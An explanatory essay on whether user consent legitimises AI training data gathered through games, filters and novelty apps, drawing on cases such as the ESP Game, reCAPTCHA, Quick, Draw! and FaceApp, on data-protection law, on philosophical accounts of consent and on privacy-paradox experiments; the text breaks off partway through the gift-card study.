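# Meaningful consent for AI training data gathered through playful consumer apps

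## How games and novelty apps become sources of training data

People who play a phone game, age their face with a filter or turn a selfie into a cartoon often supply training data for AI. They provide photographs, recordings, drawings and answers to small puzzles in return for brief amusement or a small reward. They usually also tap "agree" at some point, but philosophers, regulators and courts disagree about how much that justifies. Psychologists and economists have run experiments relevant to the question.

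The term *playful app* covers consumer games, filters, quizzes and novelty services whose data may also train AI models. A *training corpus* is the collection of data from which a model learns. Training software feeds the model an example from the corpus, compares the model's output with the desired output, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After millions of these corrections, the model works without the examples, so a company can delete a person's photo and still keep the model that was trained on it.

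A company claims *consent-based legitimacy* when it defends its corpus by saying that the people in it agreed. There are other legal and moral defences, but companies that make playful apps rely on this one more than most, since almost everyone in their data did, in some sense, choose to take part.

### Three routes from play to corpus

In the simplest case, the app's owner trains its own model on what users upload or do. In another, the owner sells or licenses the data to another company, or shares it as a favour. The app Neon paid people for recordings of their phone calls and sold the recordings to AI firms, and photos from the dating site OkCupid reached an outside AI company. In a third, less obvious case, the play itself produces *labels*, the annotations that supply the right answers for training a model, as when a player types "dog" under a picture of a dog.

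In *Cost-effective data labeling at scale*, hCaptcha, whose puzzles keep bots off websites, advertises millions of labelling tasks a day to AI companies. Website visitors produce the labels by solving the puzzles, and companies they have never heard of buy the labels. People who upload a selfie at least know they have shared a photo, but people who solve a puzzle may not realize they have provided anything of value.

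### Play that produces labels

*Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) described the ESP Game, which paired strangers online at random and showed both the same picture. Neither player could see what the other typed, and they scored when they typed the same word. They had two and a half minutes to match on as many of 15 pictures as they could. Since the players had nothing in common except the picture, the easiest way to match was to type something it showed, so each match yielded a usable label. The game then barred that word for later pairs shown the same picture, which pushed them from "man" towards more specific words.

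Between 9 August and 10 December 2003, 13,630 people playing the ESP Game produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. More than 80 per cent of them played on more than one day, and 33 played over 1,000 games each, which amounts to more than 50 hours of work rewarded only with points. Von Ahn and Dabbish listed training sets for machine learning among the uses of the labels. They also promoted the method by asking, "what if people labeled images without realizing they were doing so?" The idea is clever engineering but an awkward starting point for anyone who wants to base a dataset on consent.

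Google licensed the game in 2006, according to EduTech Wiki's *ESP game* (2013), and ran it as Image Labeler until September 2011. Google is much more open about the purpose of a later service with the same name. It tells users that their answers help verify labels on images that train models for Photos and Image Search, and that it shares some verified labels in a public dataset, Open Images.

reCAPTCHA applied the same trick to a chore. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website sets to tell people from bots. In 2008 von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA*, reported on a version that showed two distorted words, one that the system already knew and one that text-recognition software had failed to read in a scanned book or newspaper. A visitor who got the known word right had probably read the other one correctly too, and the system compared several visitors' readings before it accepted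 one. In a year people solved more than 1.2 billion of these puzzles and deciphered over 440 million words.

That first version digitised old print and trained no models. Google later added other purposes, though users still did much the same task. By 2016, Google's own description, as quoted by a contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange, listed uses including "annotating images, and building machine learning datasets". The stated purpose has since narrowed. *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* (Sheik, 2026) announced in January 2026 that from 2 April Google would handle reCAPTCHA data only on behalf of the websites that use it. Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits that handling to running the service and keeping its security effective. It does not mention puzzle answers, so their status is a little unclear.

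People play Quick, Draw!, which Google launched in 2016, for fun. The player has twenty seconds to sketch something, such as a bicycle or a cat, while a neural network guesses what it is. *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset* (Jana and Lovejoy, 2017) reported that twenty million people in 100 nations had made 800 million drawings by August 2017, and Google had released 50 million of them to the public. By November 2018 the total had passed one billion, across 345 categories, according to Google's *Introducing a Web Component and Data API for Quick, Draw!* (2018). The drawings have trained the guessing network, and *Sketch-RNN Demos* (Ha, Jongejan and Johnson, 2017) describes another model that learned to draw from millions of them.

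Quick, Draw! discloses its data use about as well as any playful app. Its creators, Jongejan, Rowley and colleagues, invite visitors on the opening screen to help teach a neural network by adding their drawings to a public dataset for machine learning research, so a player who reads that sentence knows the main facts about how the drawings will be used. The stakes are also low, though a doodle can reveal more than the player might guess. An analysis cited in Google's 2018 post found that 86 per cent of Americans drew circles counterclockwise, while 80 per cent of Japanese drew them clockwise.

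### What people hand over, and when it counts as biometric

The law treats a billion doodles differently from a billion faces. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines *biometric data* as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. An ordinary photograph of a face is personal data but not automatically biometric data, while a numerical template that software computes from the photograph to recognise the person is biometric. A voice recording and a voiceprint differ in the same way. The iris codes that the identity project World derives from its scans are clearly biometric data.

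Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, the best-known American statute on biometric privacy, covers iris and retina scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry, but excludes photographs. Courts have nevertheless let people sue companies that computed face geometry from photos. It is therefore unclear whether the act covers a filter that maps the eyes and jaw only to add wrinkles, since the filter measures a face without trying to identify the person. The Tom's Guide consumer article *Viral AI photo filters are everywhere right now* also distinguishes analysing a face from recognising someone, but notes that some privacy laws may still treat the result as biometric.

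Scans of surroundings, such as those Pokémon Go players made of real places, are not biometric, although they can capture a front door or a passer-by. Labels are not biometric either, but they can be personal data if the company stores them with the player's account.

### FaceApp in 2019

FaceApp is a photo editor developed by Wireless Lab, a Russian company. It first went viral in 2017, and again in July 2019, when a new filter showed people how they might look in old age. The panic that followed was based on a mix of facts and guesses.

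FaceApp's software learned from photographs of faces. When users complained in 2017 that its "hot" filter lightened their skin, the founder, Yaroslav Goncharov, blamed "training set bias" in a statement quoted in The FADER's *The CEO Of FaceApp Has Apologized For Its Skin-Whitening “Hot” Filter* (2017). He did not say in that statement whose faces were in the training set. In 2019 the app sent each photo that a user picked to rented cloud servers, as Goncharov confirmed to Newcomb (2019) in *Is FaceApp Safe to Use?*. Many people had assumed that the editing happened on their phones, and Fortune (2019) reported that the company then began to warn users when it uploaded a picture. A rumour that the app copied people's whole photo libraries was false, as Snopes explained in *If You Used FaceApp, Do Russians Now Own All of Your Photographs?* (2019).

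FaceApp's terms of service permitted far more than the company has been shown to have done. *FaceApp says it won't hold on to your face photos*, in Digital Trends, quotes a clause giving the company a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to modify users' photos, make derivative works from them and pass the licence on, all without payment. Users also agreed to commercial uses. The clause doesn't mention training, but it is easily broad enough to cover it. The wording probably doesn't reveal a plan to use the photos that way. Popular Science's *FaceApp is a privacy nightmare* found the licence similar to those of Twitter and Facebook, apart from its explicit reference to commercial use. Lindsey Barrett, a privacy lawyer at Georgetown, told Newcomb that FaceApp's privacy policy was bad but "not much worse than the garden-variety policy".

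FaceApp described much narrower conduct. In a statement printed in full in 9to5Mac's *Viral FaceApp raises concern about how personal photos are being used*, the company said it deleted most images within 48 hours and neither sold nor shared user data, but it did not mention training. The 48-hour limit would not rule out training, because a company can train on a photo before deleting it. Goncharov went further in BBC News' *Can you trust FaceApp with your face?*, denying that photos were used for "facial recognition training" and saying they were used only for editing. In 2020, FaceApp vice president Juggs Ravalia answered "Absolutely not" in Engadget's *FaceApp is cool again, and adamant it's not a privacy minefield* when the interviewer raised the idea of a toy app that harvests training data. FaceApp's *Privacy Policy*, in force from December 2019, likewise restricted the use of photos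 to editing.

FaceApp reportedly held more than 150 million photos, and MIT Technology Review's *Yes, FaceApp could use your face—but not for face recognition* discussed possible uses for them. It judged face recognition unlikely, since most users gave no name and one photo per person makes for poor accuracy, and considered improving FaceApp's own filters the most obvious use. Reporting in 2019 and 2020 found no evidence that FaceApp trained on its users' pictures, but users could not check the company's denial. "Only they know what's on their servers," the security researcher Will Strafach told Snopes.

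### Portraits, figurines and avatars in 2025 and 2026

Six years later the same pastime returned on general-purpose AI services. In March 2025 people began using OpenAI's ChatGPT to redraw their photos in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli, and in April they turned themselves into boxed action figures. According to TechRadar's *Everyone wants the viral AI doll*, users supplied their jobs and interests as well as their photos so that the figures' accessories would fit, and many parents uploaded pictures of their children. In May 2026, *AI image trend sparks alarm over biometric security* (Ray, 2026) described two successors, a "Mini Me" avatar that shows users as children and a face analyser that comments on skin and suggests haircuts.

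Here the permission to train is no mystery. In 2025 OpenAI told ordinary ChatGPT users that it might train on their content, uploaded images included, unless they switched off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls in the settings. The switch applied to new conversations and did not reach back to old ones. Google offered a comparable control for its Gemini app, under the name "Keep Activity". Both companies rename and rearrange these menus, so a user should look at the current version before relying on either. Smaller services vary widely. Tom's Guide advises users to check whether model training is optional, and points out that deleting the portrait app Lensa from a phone does not delete the account. (The article also promotes Bitdefender's security products, so its gloomier passages deserve some discount.)

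Outsiders cannot establish whether any particular portrait entered a training run. Luiza Jarovsky, a privacy educator, made the stronger charge that OpenAI engineered the craze to collect faces, calling it a "clever privacy trick" in remarks that TechRadar reported. Neither she nor TechRadar produced evidence of intent, and the feature is entertaining enough to explain its popularity. Ray's experts warn, more cautiously, that facial images can end up in training databases.

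### Lawful consent and the other legal bases

*Lawful consent* is agreement that meets a statute's test, and the GDPR's test has four elements. Jarovsky's legal argument, that people who upload their own photos thereby consent to OpenAI processing them, is therefore too hasty.

- **Freely given.** The person can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. A filter that will not run unless the user also allows training, which the filter does not need, is suspect.
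- **Specific.** The agreement attaches to a particular purpose. A yes to a cartoon portrait is not a yes to model training.
- **Informed.** The person knows at least who wants the data and what for.
- **Unambiguous.** The person does something that clearly signals agreement. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. FaceApp's 2019 policy treated continued use of the app as acceptance of any later change, which would be hard to defend as consent under this heading.

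Uploading a selfie for a doll picture is certainly an act, but it is an act directed at getting a doll picture.

A company may not need consent to use personal data. The GDPR requires a *legal basis* for every use, and consent is one of six. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the "legitimate interests" of the company or a third party, provided that the person's interests and rights do not override them. FaceApp told European users in its policy that processing their information to operate and improve the app was necessary for its contract with them. By that reasoning, a user who tapped "agree" was entering a contract, not giving consent as the GDPR defines it.

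When a company uses biometric data to identify people, the GDPR requires a justification beyond the legal basis. This must be either explicit consent or one of a short list of exceptions, which does not include the company's legitimate interests. An app that computes face templates to recognise its users will therefore usually need their explicit consent, while a game that collects drawings of bicycles may not need consent.

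## When consent makes a use of data permissible

A company can collect millions of taps on "agree" and still have no moral permission to use the data.

Consent can change whether an act wrongs someone. Walking into someone's house, for example, is trespassing unless they invited you in. The philosopher Heidi Hurd called this effect "moral magic". In *Murky Consent* (2024), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove applies Hurd's phrase to personal data and argues that most of what passes for consent there doesn't have this effect.

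### Valid, meaningful and lawful consent

Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023), in *Online consent*, give the usual account of *valid consent*. If Anna validly consents, Ben may do something that would have been wrong without her agreement. Her consent is valid only if she is competent, agrees freely, and knows enough about what she is agreeing to. If any of these conditions is not met, Ben does not have her permission, even if she signed.

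*Meaningful consent* also gives the person real control over what happens to the data. Writers on privacy use "meaningful" loosely. As Chomanski and Lauwaert point out, a critic who calls online consent "not meaningful" may mean that it is invalid or only that it fails to give people control. The second criticism leaves open whether the consent is valid.

Lawful consent can exist without the other two. Suppose a woman lives in an American state whose privacy law lets companies sell a customer's data unless the customer opts out. She takes a quiz on a website and never scrolls down to the small link to its privacy notice, so she never opts out. Under this approach, known as *notice and choice*, her inaction counts as agreement. Solove counted about a dozen states that had passed such laws by 2023. Her consent is lawful in her state, though the GDPR would not recognise it, and it is hard to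 see how it could be valid, since she did not know there was anything to decide.

Consent can also be valid without giving people much control over their data. A Quick, Draw! player who has read the opening screen can validly agree to add a sketch to the public dataset, but nobody can take the sketch back from researchers who have already downloaded it.

### The argument against relying on consent

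The case against consent-based legitimacy for playful apps has five steps.

1. Training a model on someone's personal data needs a justification.
2. The company's justification is that the person consented.
3. Consent justifies the training only if the person was competent, informed and free, and only if the agreement covered that use.
4. Consent in playful apps usually fails at least one of these conditions.
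5. So the corpus lacks consent-based legitimacy.

Step 1 rests on people's interest in controlling information about themselves. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve, in *What Makes Personal Data Processing by Social Networking Services Permissible?* (2022), list several such interests, including deciding how to present oneself to different people and avoiding higher prices, discrimination and harassment. A photo of someone's face affects more of these interests than their drawing of a bicycle does. A company that trains on the photo is using it for its own ends and must justify doing so, even if, as a defender of training might answer, the model picks up patterns across millions of faces and no employee looks at any particular one. Those facts could make the training easy to justify.

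A company can avoid step 2 by offering a justification other than consent, as FaceApp did when it relied on its contract with European users. The law lists contract and consent separately, but they are morally closer than this suggests, because users enter a contract by agreeing to it and can be just as ignorant of its terms.

Step 4 is a factual claim, which the experiments on giving up data for small rewards test. The word "usually" also limits the conclusion, since some people in any corpus may have read the notice, understood it and agreed gladly. The company can legitimately rely on their consent. But it defends its use of the whole corpus by saying that the people in it agreed, and that defence fails if most of them did not validly agree.

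Step 5 leaves open whether the corpus is legitimate, because a company that can no longer appeal to consent may have another defence. The use might be harmless, the public benefit might be large, or the bargain might have been fair enough that users have nothing to complain about. The company then has to argue for one of these, which takes more work than showing that users pressed a consent button.

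Philosophers and lawyers have argued most about the information condition in step 3. The other conditions raise questions too, such as whether payment undermines free choice and whether agreeing to play a game covers what the company later does with the data.

### Solove's case that users are not informed

Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, criticized the idea that the law can protect privacy by giving people rights and leaving them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks themselves. He gave four reasons why their consent is often not meaningful. People do not read privacy policies, and those who read them do not understand them. Those who understand them often lack the background knowledge to make an informed choice. Even well-informed readers may decide badly because of common distortions in decision-making.

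Few people read the terms they agree to. Solove cites a finding that only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and another that making people click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by 1 per cent. The time required makes it unfair to blame laziness. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading every relevant privacy notice would take about 200 hours a year, and policies have grown since. Google's took two minutes to read in 1999 and thirty by 2018.

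An app's designer can help people read and understand a consent request, as the makers of Quick, Draw! did, but giving them the background knowledge they need is harder, particularly for AI training. Someone deciding whether to give a company a photo of their face would want to know what a model can learn from it, what other data the company will combine it with, and who will be using the model in five years. Solove argued that many privacy harms come from pieces of data that different organisations gather over time, so a person who studies each request carefully can still miss the danger. A notice short enough for people to read would leave most of this out.

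The argument is persuasive, but it can be taken too far. If valid consent required people to foresee every consequence, hardly anyone could consent to surgery, a mortgage or a marriage. A sensible information condition would require only that people know what kind of use they are agreeing to and what its main risks are. Many users of playful apps would probably not meet even this condition, if they have no idea that their data is used for training.

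In 2013 Solove still thought consent had a place, and recommended that privacy law pay more attention to later uses of data and add more substantive rules. *Murky Consent* is more pessimistic about consent and more specific about the rules. Solove argues there that stronger consent mechanisms do not cure people's ignorance and can make matters worse, because a company with a documented "yes" from every user feels entitled to do more with the data. Solove thinks abolishing consent would be even worse, since governments would have to micromanage nearly every use of personal data and people would lose the freedom to make even foolish choices.

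Solove proposes treating most privacy consent as a weak, revocable licence that a regulator or court can find invalid. A company relying on this licence would have four duties. It must ask for consent in a way that suits the risk, without trickery. It must respect people's reasonable expectations about how it will use their data. It must also put their interests before its own, and it must not expose them or society to unreasonable risk.

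Solove gives AI training as one example. Under many current laws, a company that wants to train on its users' data can add a sentence to its privacy notice or show users a box to accept, and many will go along with it. Under the duty to respect expectations, the added sentence would not make the training permissible if people would not reasonably expect it.

The reasonable expectations test is attractive, but it has a weakness. Solove ties these expectations to common social norms and practices, which change. If enough photo apps train on selfies for long enough, people will come to expect it, and the companies will have loosened the rule by ignoring it. The other duties would then have to limit this use of data. The duty of loyalty looks strong enough to do so, but it is unclear how any company training a commercial model on its users' photos could satisfy it.

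In *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, Bougiakiotis (2026) argues for the abolition that Solove rejects. Bougiakiotis rejects the assumptions that privacy would be well protected if ordinary people could decide as well as ideal decision-makers, and that sharing data mainly concerns the person who shares it. If Bougiakiotis is right, making users better informed would not be enough.

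### The right not to know

Chomanski and Lauwaert think the critics misunderstand how ignorance affects consent. They begin with medicine, where many ethicists hold that patients may refuse information about their own health. Patients may refuse a beneficial operation, so it would be odd if they could not refuse beneficial information. Some people would also suffer badly from knowing that they are likely to develop dementia. And if respect for people's choices supports a right to be told, it also supports a right not to be told.

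The next step is to apply these reasons to privacy policies. Refusing to read one is much less serious than refusing surgery. People also have a real interest in not reading them, since reading them all would cost Americans an estimated $780 billion a year in lost productive time. And people are entitled to decide what information they take in.

Chomanski and Lauwaert then use a well-known example from medical ethics to argue that people who decline information can still consent validly. A committed Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids blood transfusions, asks a doctor to do everything possible but does not want to know whether that will include a transfusion. If the doctor gives one, the patient cannot claim to have been assaulted. The patient's consent was uninformed but still valid, because the patient had chosen not to know.

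Finally, they argue that ordinary users make the same choice when they could open the policy with a click but tap "I accept" instead. These users have declined the information by their conduct, so their consent is presumptively valid, meaning that it stands unless someone shows a good reason to set it aside.

On this view a person can also give up control without losing autonomy. A landlord does so by signing a lease, and an employee by taking a job. People can also reasonably decide without knowing all the relevant facts, if they expect that learning more would take more time and effort than it is worth. Few people, for example, study injury statistics before they join an amateur rugby team.

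Chomanski and Lauwaert defend online consent only against the charge that it is uninformed, and set aside whether users are free and competent. They do not excuse companies for writing impenetrable policies. They also accept that serious harm to other people can override the right not to know, but assume that agreeing to a privacy policy does not generally risk substantial harm to third parties. That assumption is doubtful for AI training. A user's photo may show a friend who did not consent, and a model trained on willing users' data can be used to analyse people who have never used the app.

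In the transfusion example, Chomanski and Lauwaert contrast a patient who asks not to be told with one who makes clear that their faith matters, but has no idea that a transfusion is likely and never declines to hear about it. They call the second patient's consent "normatively suspect". So a person cannot waive information without some idea of what it concerns. A user who suspects that a photo app reuses photos, and doesn't care enough to check, resembles the first patient, while one who assumes that the app deletes the photo once the portrait is ready is much more like the second.

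Chomanski and Lauwaert cite surveys by the economist Caleb Fuller to show that users are not ignorant about data collection. In these surveys, 89 per cent of respondents knew that Google collects personal data about them, and 81 per cent knew that it uses search history and location to target advertising. Many overestimated how many uses Google made of their data. These are good reasons to doubt that internet users are naive about advertising, but they are little evidence of whether someone playing with a face filter has ever thought about model training. The two philosophers also acknowledge that they are assuming the findings extend from Google to other platforms.

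Wolmarans and Voorhoeve, however, cite studies in which most users wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy could not share their data without permission. People who believe this and skip the policy are relying on a protection they think they have, so it would be perverse to treat their tap as a decision to accept whatever the policy contains.

Chomanski and Lauwaert's argument still requires a change to step 3. Consent can be valid if the person was informed or knowingly declined to be. Critics of playful apps therefore need evidence of what users believed when they skipped the policy, not just evidence that they skipped it.

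### Looking at the bargain as well as the tap

Mills (2022) argues in *Consent and the Right to Privacy* that the poor consent users typically give can legitimize a data practice that is reasonable in its own right, but not an exploitative one. Mills rejects both the view that consent can legitimize virtually any data practice and the view that it is so defective as to be meaningless.

Mills argues that consent still matters even though the practice has to be reasonable anyway, because many valuable data practices would not be legitimate without it. Similarly, a distracted "sure, fine" gives a neighbour permission to borrow a ladder, which they would not have if they took it without asking, however good their reason. But the same reply would not entitle them to the house. If Mills is right, step 3 is too rigid, because the quality of consent needed depends on what the company wants to do.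 The view depends heavily on what counts as "exploitative", and honest people could easily disagree about whether a free cartoon is a fair return for a training photo.

Bietti (2020) takes a much stricter view in *Consent as a Free Pass*, arguing that consent can change what people owe each other only where the right in question is one a person can give up, the agreement does no significant harm to third parties, and no objectionable imbalance of power has shaped the decision. In a playground example of the power condition, Bill lets John eat his snack. Nobody has threatened Bill today, but John has bullied him repeatedly in the past, so Bill's agreement does not make the arrangement acceptable.

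Bietti argues that online platforms fail these tests so regularly that the "agree" button has become a free pass for intrusive uses of data and shifts responsibility to users for outcomes that nobody could reasonably have chosen. Bietti criticizes the general practice of relying on such buttons, so the argument does not depend on showing that any one person's tap was invalid.

Bietti wrote about platforms such as Facebook, and only part of the argument applies to playful apps. Refusing a cartoon filter's terms means going without a cartoon, a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the network where all one's friends are, so the imbalance of power is smaller in that respect. But the company still knows far more than the user about what it will do with the photo, and Bietti counts knowledge gaps among the things that can spoil consent. The concern about third parties applies in full.

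Wolmarans and Voorhoeve agree that users rarely give informed and autonomous consent, but argue against requiring it. To meet this requirement, a company might have to quiz people before letting them in. That would shut out those with less education or less skill at taking tests, many of whom could reasonably judge the service worth having, and waste everyone else's time. A requirement that covers only the quality of each person's consent also would not address how millions of separate agreements affect other people and the distribution of power.

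Wolmarans and Voorhoeve use T. M. Scanlon's theory of the value of choice, on which a company may use people's data if it has given them good enough options. Having a choice can be valuable because it helps people get what they want and avoid harm, because it lets them express who they are, or because being asked shows respect. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve judge the options by what a range of real users, with their habits and biases, are likely to do with them. They also consider the effects on third parties and what it would cost the company to offer better options. If the terms are good and the risks small, the company may use the data even if the user "has simply ticked a box out of habit".

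Wolmarans and Voorhoeve discuss a personality test that resembles a playful consumer app. In 2014 Global Science Research paid Facebook users to take the test. Its app harvested data from the 270,000 people who took it and from their Facebook friends, an estimated 72 million people in all. The data went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which used it to develop targeted advertising. Users had agreed to a Facebook privacy policy that allowed the app this access, but those who took the test complained that the use went beyond anything they had intended. A critic who insists on autonomous consent would object that Facebook had buried the important facts in long and complex terms. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve add that Facebook could easily have given people better options, for example by closing off messages that it had labelled private.

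Under their approach, the corpus lacks consent-based legitimacy, but that doesn't settle whether the company may use it. The company has to defend the options it offered users. Outsiders can at least inspect those options, whereas nobody can inspect what a user understood when they tapped. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which options are good enough, and a company will be tempted to decide that its own are.

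### One selfie, several verdicts

Suppose Joanna, a competent adult, uploads a selfie to a free app that makes cartoon portraits. A line above the button says that by continuing she accepts the privacy policy, and links to it. A sentence far down the policy allows the company to use uploads to develop its own and its partners' models. Joanna doesn't open the policy. The company trains its portrait filter on her selfie, and later licenses the photo to a firm that trains face-recognition software. None of these writers discusses her case, so the table applies their general views to it.

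| View | Training the portrait filter | Licensing the selfie for face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Solove in 2013 | Her consent is not meaningful | Her consent is not meaningful |
| Solove in 2024 | Allowed if people would reasonably expect it and the company meets its other duties | Not allowed on the strength of her tap |
| Chomanski and Lauwaert | Her consent is presumptively valid | Her consent is presumptively valid, but harm to others could override it |
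| Mills | Her consent is enough if the practice is reasonable | Her consent is not enough if the practice is exploitative |
| Bietti | The company cannot rest its case on an "agree" button | The same, and the risk to third parties makes the case worse |
| Wolmarans and Voorhoeve | Allowed if her options were good enough, whatever she understood | Probably not allowed |

The verdicts in the middle column depend on details missing from the story. For Chomanski and Lauwaert, it matters what Joanna assumed. If she had a vague idea that such apps reuse photos, her tap looks like a decision not to bother with the particulars. If she thought the company would delete the selfie within the hour, she has not waived anything, and the presumption in favour of her consent is doubtful.

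Wolmarans and Voorhoeve would look at the app's settings. The filter can draw Joanna's portrait whether or not the company trains on her photo, so a switch that turns training off should cost the company little, and ChatGPT already has one. The default also matters, because people tend not to change it. If the app offered no switch, or hid it, Joanna would have had a worse choice than the company could easily have given her.

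The face-recognition licence is hard to justify on most of these views. People who ask for a cartoon don't expect anything like it, Joanna gets nothing extra for it, and the finished software will identify strangers who never used the app. Chomanski and Lauwaert come closest to allowing it, but they would have to drop their assumption about third parties to judge it properly.

A survey showing that almost nobody opens the app's privacy policy would therefore matter a lot to Solove (2013) and to hardly anyone else in the table. A survey of what users expected to happen to their photos, or a record of the choices the app gave them, would be more useful.

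## Experiments on giving up data for small rewards

People who say they care about privacy often give up personal data minutes later for very little in return. Researchers call this reported gap between stated concern and disclosure the *privacy paradox*. It matters for consent because a company can defend its training data by arguing that users chose to hand it over, and critics can respond that the same users said they cared about privacy.

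The review *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* traces the term "privacy paradox" to work published in 2001 and 2007. As an example, it notes that surveys find internet users highly concerned about the collection of their data, but one study found that users valued their own browsing history at about €7, roughly the price of a Big Mac meal. Cofone (2026) rejects the term in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, which includes an experiment with vouchers, and argues that people only seem to give their privacy away.

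### Pizza, wallets and encryption at MIT

The best-known experiment on the paradox began as a student project to give away Bitcoin, a digital currency. In the autumn of 2014, the MIT Bitcoin Club raised money from alumni to give each of the university's 4,494 undergraduates $100 in Bitcoin. The 3,108 who signed up had to answer some questions and choose a digital wallet, the software that holds the currency. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) used this sign-up process to study privacy. The study has since appeared in MIS Quarterly as *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, with Alex Moehring as an additional author (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026).

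Before choosing a wallet, students rated from 1 to 5 how much it mattered to them whether their peers, the wallet company or the government could track their transactions. The researchers classed 38 per cent as strongly preferring privacy from peers, 55 per cent from the company and 42 per cent from the government. They could compare these stated preferences with what the students did. They also randomly varied three features of the sign-up process: an offer of pizza, the order of the wallets on the page, and a passage about encryption.

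In the well-known pizza experiment, the sign-up form asked every student to list five friends whose Bitcoin addresses they would like to know. Half the students then saw an extra question that promised one free pizza and asked them to "list 3 friends you would like to share a pizza with". Students answered both questions with their friends' MIT email addresses, which the researchers checked against the university's directory. The researchers counted a student as protecting their friends only if every address the student gave was invalid, since a single wrong address might be a typing error.

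Among the 1,543 students who answered both questions, about 5 per cent gave only invalid addresses when offered nothing, and 2.5 per cent did so when offered pizza. Athey and colleagues correctly describe this as a 54 per cent fall, but it amounts to about 44 students. In the full sample, 6 per cent gave only invalid addresses when offered nothing.

Nearly all the students had already given their friends' real addresses for free, so the pizza can have changed the behaviour of only a small minority. The popular account, as in the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017), is that students sold out their friends for pizza. Even the small effect is hard to attribute to the pizza, because the two questions also differed in wording, purpose and the number of friends requested. A student might well ignore a request about Bitcoin addresses and still name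 three people to eat with. Many also had little left to protect after answering the first question.

The information students gave up was not very secret. The researchers could look up the email addresses in an online directory, so students mainly revealed who their friends were. Athey and colleagues cite a survey in which 60 per cent of consumers said they would never feel comfortable sharing their list of contacts, but a whole contact list gives away much more than a few university addresses.

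Students with strong privacy preferences responded to the offer of pizza in much the same way as the others. This may not be an example of the privacy paradox, because the preferences concerned the tracking of Bitcoin payments. A student could consistently object to the government tracking their payments and not mind naming some friends.

The wallet choices test students' stated preferences more directly, because the wallets differed in the same kinds of privacy that students had rated. No wallet was best for privacy from the public, the wallet company and the government all at once. Bank-like wallets pool their customers' transactions, which hides them from the public, but the company sees everything and has to comply with rules against money laundering. The open-source wallet Electrum doesn't need a company and makes government tracking harder, but each transaction is recorded under a pseudonym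 on Bitcoin's public ledger.

Students saw four wallets in random order. When a bank-like wallet was listed first, 78 per cent of students chose one, compared with 65 per cent when it was lower down. Electrum's share was 12 per cent when it was first and 8 per cent otherwise. These effects are large given that choosing a wallet lower on a list of four takes almost no extra effort.

Half the students saw only each wallet's name, logo and short description. The other half also saw a comparison of the wallets' strengths and weaknesses in privacy, security and convenience. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2018) presented regression results in slides with the same title as the working paper. These results can be used to calculate the percentage of students who chose a wallet that was best for each kind of privacy, both when such a wallet was listed first and when it was not.

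| Privacy from | Short description, best wallet first | Short description, best wallet lower | Full comparison, best wallet first | Full comparison, best wallet lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 73 | 56 | 82 | 74 |
| The wallet company | 38 | 19 | 19 | 12 |
| The government | 9 | 7 | 15 | 9 |

The full comparison reduced the effect of position from roughly 18 percentage points to 8 for privacy from the public and from the company. For privacy from the government, the effect grew from about 2 points to 6. Students who saw the comparison were also much less likely to choose a wallet that kept their transactions private from companies, perhaps because they learned from it how easily a bank-like wallet converts Bitcoin into dollars.

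Athey and colleagues conclude in the 2026 version that more information about privacy trade-offs does not stop people from acting against their stated preferences. That may be right, but the earlier figures show that the information changed students' choices a good deal, just not consistently towards privacy.

The passage about encryption described Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. PGP protected only the message in which students sent the researchers their wallet address, not their later payments. Of the students offered this extra step, 55 per cent tried it, and about half of those gave up and took the easier option.

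Students who saw the passage did slightly less to avoid surveillance, although the researchers had expected it to make them more careful. The share using a mixing service, which pools payments to make them harder to trace, fell from 2.3 to about 1.2 per cent. Among students with bank-like wallets, the share who avoided linking the wallet to a bank account fell from 88 to 85 per cent. In the 2018 slides, both differences are only weakly significant, and the difference in how many students withheld their phone number or home address from the wallet company is not significant. Athey and colleagues call the encryption results "only suggestive". It is plausible that irrelevant reassurance makes people less careful, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

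### Two gift cards and two prices for privacy

There are two ways to put a price on privacy. *Willingness to accept* is the least money a person would take to give up privacy they already have, and *willingness to pay* is the most they would spend to get privacy they lack. If people placed a stable value on their data, the two amounts should be close.

Even with ordinary goods, people often value something more because they already have it. Economists call this the *endowment effect*. Grossklags and Acquisti (2007) describe the classic demonstration, in which experimenters give some people a mug and others a pen, then offer to swap. Most people keep the item they were given.

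In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein tested whether the endowment effect applies to personal data. Over three weekend days at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, research assistants asked women entering two clothing stores to fill in a short survey about spending money, and 349 took part. The survey was a pretext for handing out gift cards.

The women chose between a $10 anonymous card, which would not link their names to their purchases, and a $12 identified card, which would. Some started with the anonymous card and others with the identified one, and both groups could swap for the other card. Two more groups started with no card and chose one after reading about the two cards, with each group reading about them in a different order. The bins of cards were within arm's reach, so swapping took hardly any effort.

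According to standard economic theory, a shopper should take the anonymous card if she values $10 with anonymity more than $12 without it, regardless of which card she was holding a minute earlier. Since the researchers assigned the women to groups at random, the theory predicts that about the same share of each group will choose the anonymous card.

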